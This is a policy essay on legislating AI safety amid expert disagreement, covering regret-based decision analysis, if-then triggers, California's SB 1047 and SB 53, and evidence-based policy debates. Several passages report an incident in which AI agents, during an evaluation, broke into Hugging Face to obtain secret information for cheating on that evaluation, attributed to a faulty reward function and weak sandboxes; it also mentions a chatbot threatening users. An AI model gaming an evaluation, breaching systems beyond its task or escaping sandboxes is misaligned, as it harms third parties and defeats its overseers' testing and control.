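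A politician who dismisses the danger may believe it is small or may want to protect the industry, and public statements alone don't show which. A president who values the industry for its effect on the stock market has a reason to call the warnings a hoax whether or not he believes them. The debate over chip exports is better evidence, because restrictions on chips also cost American companies money. Johnson supported adding such restrictions to the annual defence bill. His willingness to limit the industry when the threat is China suggests that he does consider loss of control the smaller danger. Trump's motives are less clear. His administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to approved Chinese customers, so fear of China can't be his only reason for opposing limits on AI companies.

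The record therefore suggests that waiting explains much of the companies' behavior, and different aims much of Congress's. Johnson's position is consistent with a lower estimate of the danger, while Trump may have both commercial aims and doubts about the danger.

None of this shows that Congress should have passed a law in September. The House would have been in session for only four days to consider a Senate text that nobody had published. Even a law enacted on 18 September might have come too late for Amodei's shortest forecast. If it had allowed 180 days to write rules on outside verifiers, as the FRONTIER Act does, the rules would have been due in mid-March 2027, around the earliest date in his forecast. Emergency powers could have taken effect sooner, but they are the ones that most worry the Cato Institute. But waiting for the new Congress used up nearly four months of a period that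 Amodei thought might last only six.

The harm from having no testing law also depends on how well voluntary testing works. Hawley said in September that the administration was already doing some of what his bill requires, and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it". If every frontier developer cooperates, his bill would add little testing in the short run. It would matter much more if a developer refused or a later administration stopped asking for tests.

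## Policies that do not require experts to agree

Experts may never agree on how fast AI will progress, but legislators still have to vote. They can look for a policy that works tolerably well whichever experts turn out to be right, or one that people with opposite fears can support. California has been trying to do both since 2024, with mixed results.

### Comparing policies without agreed probabilities

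Uncertainty is "deep" when people can't settle on a probability for each possible future. Analysts at the RAND Corporation and elsewhere developed robust decision-making for such cases. The analyst works out how each policy would perform in many futures, looks for those in which it fails badly, and tries to change the policy so that it fails less badly. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* cites an early application, a 1996 paper on climate change by Lempert, Schlesinger and Bankes.

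One common way to compare policies is by regret, which is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best policy available for that future. The usual rule, described in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

Suppose a legislature is choosing between no rule, a rule requiring developers to admit auditors and report incidents, and a licensing system that requires permission to release a frontier system. The payoffs below are invented. Zero is the payoff of having no rule when progress is slow, and regrets are in brackets.

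| Policy | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No rule | 0 (0) | −4 (3) | −20 (18) | 18 |
| Audit and reporting duty | −1 (1) | −1 (0) | −8 (6) | 6 |
| Licensing | −8 (8) | −3 (2) | −2 (0) | 8 |

With rapid progress, for example, licensing is the best policy at −2. Having no rule scores −20, so its regret is 18. The audit duty has the smallest maximum regret, 6, although it is the best policy in only one of the three columns.

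The table also shows that experts can disagree considerably about the probabilities and still choose the audit duty. A sceptic who gives slow, moderate and rapid progress 70%, 25% and 5% expects −1.35 from the audit duty, −2 from no rule and −6.45 from licensing. A worried expert who gives them 20%, 50% and 30% expects −3.1 from the audit duty, −3.7 from licensing and −8 from no rule. Both choose the audit duty. Only people with more extreme views would choose differently, such as someone who is 90% sure of slow progress and thinks rapid progress almost impossible, or someone who puts the probability of rapid progress at 60%.

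This method removes the need to agree on probabilities, but people still have to agree on the payoffs. Climate researchers can calculate theirs. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compared policies across 100 versions of the models that link the economy and the climate. Nobody has models like that for AI policy, so the −8 for audits under rapid progress is a guess. A researcher who thinks audits would hardly reduce the danger might use −11 instead. The audit duty's largest regret would then be 9, and licensing would rank first.

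A more basic objection is that adding an option can change the ranking of the others. Suppose we add a complete halt to frontier development, worth −25 if progress would otherwise be slow, −15 if moderate and +1 if rapid. Its largest regret is 25, so nobody following the rule would choose it. But it is the best policy if progress would otherwise be rapid, so adding it raises the audit duty's regret in that case to 9. Licensing's regret there rises only to 3 and its largest regret is still 8, so anyone following the rule would now choose licensing. A lobbyist who wanted licensing could therefore get it by proposing a halt that she knew would be rejected.

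Choosing the policy with the best worst outcome avoids this problem, because adding an option doesn't change the scores of the others. However, the audit duty and licensing tie at −8 under this rule, which *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* warns is often too conservative. A legislator who uses regret instead can add and remove options to see whether the winner changes. If it does, she should check the payoffs more closely before relying on the result.

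### Rules that tighten when a test result appears

The audit duty does worst when progress is rapid, so the obvious fix is to make it stricter in that case. The law could do this with an if-then commitment, which is a promise to take a specified step if a specified thing happens. For example, it could replace the audit duty with licensing once any system passes a named test, such as carrying out a complete attack on a well-defended network without human help.

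Suppose this version yields −1, −1 and −4. The last figure is worse than licensing's −2 because licensing starts late under this version. The regrets are then 1, 0 and 2, so the largest falls from 6 to 2. A sceptic who expects slow progress should have little reason to oppose the extra clause, since he thinks nothing will trigger it for a long time. If he still objects, he probably disagrees about licensing itself, and more argument about the pace of progress won't change his mind.

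These figures assume a test that both sides trust. If the test misses the danger, the legislature is back at −8 with a regret of 6. A false alarm when progress is slow is worse, with a regret of 8, because it brings in unnecessary licensing. Developers also have reasons to train systems to stay just short of the named result. Systems can cheat too. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that the agents that broke into Hugging Face were after secret information that would help them cheat on an evaluation.

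The trigger also has to fire in time. That attack happened during the evaluation, so a rule that waited for the evaluation's results would have come too late to prevent it. Setting the trigger well below the level of real danger is safer, though it causes more false alarms. The licensing office must also be ready to work when the trigger fires. The FRONTIER Act's 180 days for writing rules on verifiers suggests how long preparation could take if officials start from nothing.

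Finally, the legislature has to pass the stricter part while the danger still looks hypothetical. Otherwise the clause is only a promise to vote later. AI companies' responsible scaling policies have the same if-then form, but a company can rewrite its own policy. The Senate's testing bill has no pass mark and no such trigger.

If legislators refuse to vote in advance, a weaker substitute is to keep a strict bill drafted for a crisis, as in the earlier example. Whittlestone recommends this in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*.

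### Agreeing on a measure for different reasons

Legislators often agree on what to do without agreeing on why. Sunstein (1995) argues in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* that this is normal in law. Judges who can't agree on a general principle settle the case on narrower grounds they all accept. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, Sunstein (2007) also describes the reverse, where people agree on an abstract phrase such as "freedom of speech" but disagree about what it requires.

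Stix and Maas (2021) apply the idea to AI in *Bridging the Gap*. They wanted people worried about existing harms, such as biased algorithms, to work with people worried about much more powerful future systems. They think such an agreement makes sense when the underlying dispute won't be settled soon and the practical problem is urgent. Their examples include limits on military AI, norms for publishing research that others could misuse, and measures against AI-made disinformation. One person may support the disinformation measures to protect next year's election, and another because they think a misinformed society would handle a later AI crisis badly.

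In nanotechnology, a public quarrel between two leading figures in 2003 came to define the field and may have weakened its influence on policy. But a group of technical and social scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s kept a high level of agreement on concrete goals, and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting those systems.

Agreement for different reasons can resemble the spurious unanimity discussed earlier, but it differs when the supporters' expectations are compatible. In Mongin's bridge example, the villagers' expectations contradict each other, so some of them must be wrong about what the bridge will do. By contrast, an audit that checks for both biased decisions and dangerous abilities could give both of Stix and Maas's groups what they want. A legislator can tell the two cases apart by asking whether each supporter would still want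 the measure if the other supporters' predictions came true.

Stix and Maas acknowledge three weaknesses in these agreements. They can be brittle, because nobody has worked out their limits and a new development may suddenly split the supporters. They are stopgaps, and settling early on one policy may cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to a better one. They can also be too vague to do any good. Nearly everyone will support "developers should be responsible", but it will change nothing, whereas a certification scheme with named safety tests is specific enough to accept or reject. The White House accord's clause on external auditors is also somewhat vague.

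### Resilience policies and their critics

*AI as Normal Technology*, the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that predicted slow adoption, also proposes a way to make policy without consensus. It argues that experts' worldviews will continue to differ and that probabilities of AI catastrophe are too poorly grounded for cost-benefit analysis. It recommends that policymakers prefer measures that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them prove wrong.

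The essay sorts its resilience policies into four groups and calls the first three "no regret" policies because they should help whatever AI turns out to be. The first group protects institutions that AI could weaken, such as a free press. The second builds knowledge and capacity, for example by funding research on risks, requiring transparency from developers and hiring technical staff in government. The third consists of direct precautions such as early-warning systems, incident reports and whistleblower protections. In the table's sense, a policy has no regret only if it is the best available in every column. Few real policies could meet that standard, and even the audit duty loses a point when progress is slow.

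The fourth group includes releasing models openly and having several regulators instead of one. These would help if AI is a normal technology, but might make a superintelligence harder to control. Licensing has the opposite problem. According to the essay, it would concentrate AI in a few companies, so one stolen model or shared flaw could do enormous damage. The essay therefore argues that compromise won't work for these measures, since each would worsen the outcome one side fears.

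The essay also objects to licensing on the principle that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. But allowing development imposes a risk on people who reasonably reject the developers' beliefs. David Krueger, whose group Evitable wants to end what it calls the race to replace humanity, made this complaint when OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. He said he would praise the company "when they stop putting my life at risk", according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*.

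People who fear extinction find resilience too weak because it relies on surviving failures and learning from them. Incident reports would come too late if the first serious failure caused extinction. The essay doubts that uncontrollable superintelligence is a coherent prospect, so people who agree with the essay give this objection little weight. Whether resilience is enough therefore depends on the dispute it was supposed to avoid. A person who is unsure could still adopt the first three groups of policies now, as long as doing so doesn't use up the political will for stronger ones.

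In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, Branch (2026) argues that companies with strong commercial reasons to hurry should not decide how to test their own models, and asks Congress for enforceable standards. This argument counts against voluntary measures more than against resilience, since a government can make reporting and transparency compulsory.

Krueger and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, interpreted the Hugging Face attack differently, but either could support closer monitoring of models during tests without accepting the other's account. Krueger saw a threat to his life. Khlaaf objected to talk of AI going "rogue" and said the causes were a faulty reward function, used on a task that people had assigned, and poor understanding of the limits of sandboxes (isolated test environments).

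### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the California bill that Soares helped advise on, in February 2024. The final version covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, while Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them for work on neural networks, opposed it. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent computer scientist at Stanford, also opposed it.

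Companies and politicians also disagreed about the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, Elon Musk supported it, and Anthropic said after amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The Democratic legislature passed it over the objections of some of the state's best-known Democrats in Washington. Eight members of Congress from California, including Zoe Lofgren, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that there was little scientific evidence of the mass casualties the bill was meant to prevent (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

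Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's AI safety bill, on 29 September 2024. He said that California's approach must rest on empirical evidence and science, and that a threshold based on size could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous. He then asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment to lead an expert group.

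*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025) counted simulations, deliberate attempts to make systems misbehave and the history of other technologies as evidence, so policymakers would not have to wait for observed harms. It supported its case for transparency with the history of tobacco, where companies suppressed independent research. It also argued that early decisions matter because they shape what a technology becomes.

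Wiener's next bill, SB 53, adopted key elements of the report, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Newsom signed it exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Goodwin (2025), another law firm, describes SB 1047 as the stricter version of SB 53.

| Provision | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No |
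| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports to the state | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes, for fewer employees |

California requires frontier developers with revenues above $500 million a year to publish a safety plan. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

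*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators traded away safety and liability provisions under pressure from technology companies. Late amendments also narrowed the definition of a protected whistleblower, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

There is little sign that experts came to agree about the danger in the time between the two bills. *AI as Normal Technology*, which came out in that period, described the dispute over SB 1047 as the first time the sceptics formed an organised camp, and predicted that both camps would last. The debate had moved from whether a model might be too dangerous to release, which people could not settle, to what companies should disclose. Li could oppose the first bill and then help write the report behind the second without changing her estimate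 of the risk.

According to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, Anthropic endorsed SB 53 because the bill relied on disclosure instead of prescribing technical methods, and because Anthropic did not want to wait for the federal law it still preferred. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI opposed the bill. The law therefore did not have every company's support, but it needed only enough to pass and a governor willing to sign it.

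### The first year of SB 53

The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and the Hugging Face attack was its first big test. Pho reports that the state said the attack did not meet the threshold for a report. According to National Law Review's summary, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, and this one hurt nobody. A model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls also counts. That seems closer to what happened, but the state evidently did not think the attack qualified.

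The law's main purpose is to produce evidence, yet the public learned of the most important AI incident of the year from the victim and then from OpenAI's own statement. Officials may have learned something useful from the quarterly risk summaries, but outsiders can't see them. Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed the original bill, SB 1047. It might have done better, since it required yearly audits and set a shorter reporting deadline, though its ban covered only releases.

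The incident did change one company's position. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another company's security. It also asked for stronger protection against models that get round a developer's own controls, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Three weeks later the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the existing law by not publishing risk assessments it had promised for its latest models, including one on loss of control (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the allegation is correct, the state will have to show whether a fine of up to $1 million matters to a company of OpenAI's size.

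Other states have copied the approach. New York passed a similar law in 2025, and in 2026 Illinois became the first state to require outside safety auditors, a requirement California had dropped. The legislators who wrote the three laws do not seem to think they are enough. On 4 September, Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois asked the leading companies to negotiate a pacing agreement with independent verification. They said AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act, KTVU reports.

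*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer and eleven other contributors, calls SB 53 a critical first step. It says California still needs better evaluators, fuller information about serious incidents and a response to AI that fully automates its own development. Some of its contributors have since changed jobs. Cuéllar is now at Anthropic, and Michael Chen is at the state office that receives the incident reports. Such moves can spread expertise, but they make it harder to find a reviewer with no stake in the answer.

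The evidence so far suggests that a disclosure law can pass while experts disagree, and that its definitions limit how useful it is. The threshold for reporting an incident was also a compromise. Requiring reports only after someone is injured suits people who think most AI incidents are ordinary software faults, but people who see a harmless escape as a warning need to hear about it sooner.

### How much evidence a rule should wait for

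The dispute between Lofgren and Wiener continued among researchers. In 2024, Rishi Bommasani and 16 others called for "evidence-based" AI policy, arguing that the evidence for a risk should meet a high standard before governments adopt highly committal measures.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that waiting for evidence before regulating can stop governments from getting it. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers study what is easy to measure, and there is no record of a kind of disaster that has never happened. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it exploded in 1986. Those successes were weak evidence of safety, since a shuttle with a one-in-ten chance of disaster on each launch would survive nine launches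 39% of the time.

They also point out that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies asked for more evidence to delay regulation, and that the 2024 article did not disclose ties between five of its authors and AI companies. The ties are a reason to check the argument carefully, but they don't show that it is wrong.

The most useful distinction Casper and colleagues draw is between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules, which govern how they do it. Thin evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to introduce reporting requirements quickly, because the reports will supply the missing evidence. Casper and colleagues list 15 process measures, from registering models to protecting whistleblowers. By a rough count, SB 53 covers five of them, and the Illinois law adds outside audits.

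They call the downside of registering a model practically negligible, since the worst case is some unnecessary paperwork. This seems right for registration but not for some of the other measures. An outside assessment could take months, or expose a company's secrets if the assessor is careless. The testing bill is a process rule if a developer only has to take the test, but a substantive one if a bad result can block a release. So a legislator who accepts the distinction could support the Senate's version now and still want more evidence before adding a pass mark.

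The two sides had moved closer by July 2025. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025) says that policy should help to generate evidence as well as follow it, and that expert disagreement can prompt governments to speed up that work. Li, Chayes and Cuéllar co-wrote the paper, which appeared a month after their report for California. The two sides still disagree about what to do if the evidence stays thin. Casper and colleagues quote a former research head at British American Tobacco who came to think that a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction. Someone who fears hasty bans could answer that a government allowed to act without proof needs some other limit on what it does.

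Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) summarises the article as expressing hope for scientific consensus, including consensus about what is uncertain. It names as a starting point the international scientific report on AI safety, which began with almost 100 experts and a nomination process involving 30 countries. Bengio chairs the report, and its second full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, appeared in February 2026.

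The report recommends no particular policy and describes disagreements without averaging them. On loss of control, for example, the 2025 edition said that some experts thought it implausible in the next several years, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. This avoids the mistake in the public version of the Iraq estimate, which left out the dissent. But a minister can't tell from the report how many experts hold each view or how good their forecasting records are, and "fairly unlikely" could mean 2% or 20%. LEAP's percentages would usefully supplement these descriptions.

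The 2026 edition treats a slowdown, steady improvement and a sharp acceleration in AI progress by 2030 as all plausible. These scenarios roughly match the three columns of the regret table. Governments would still have to fill in the payoffs, and an audit and reporting duty would give them better figures.
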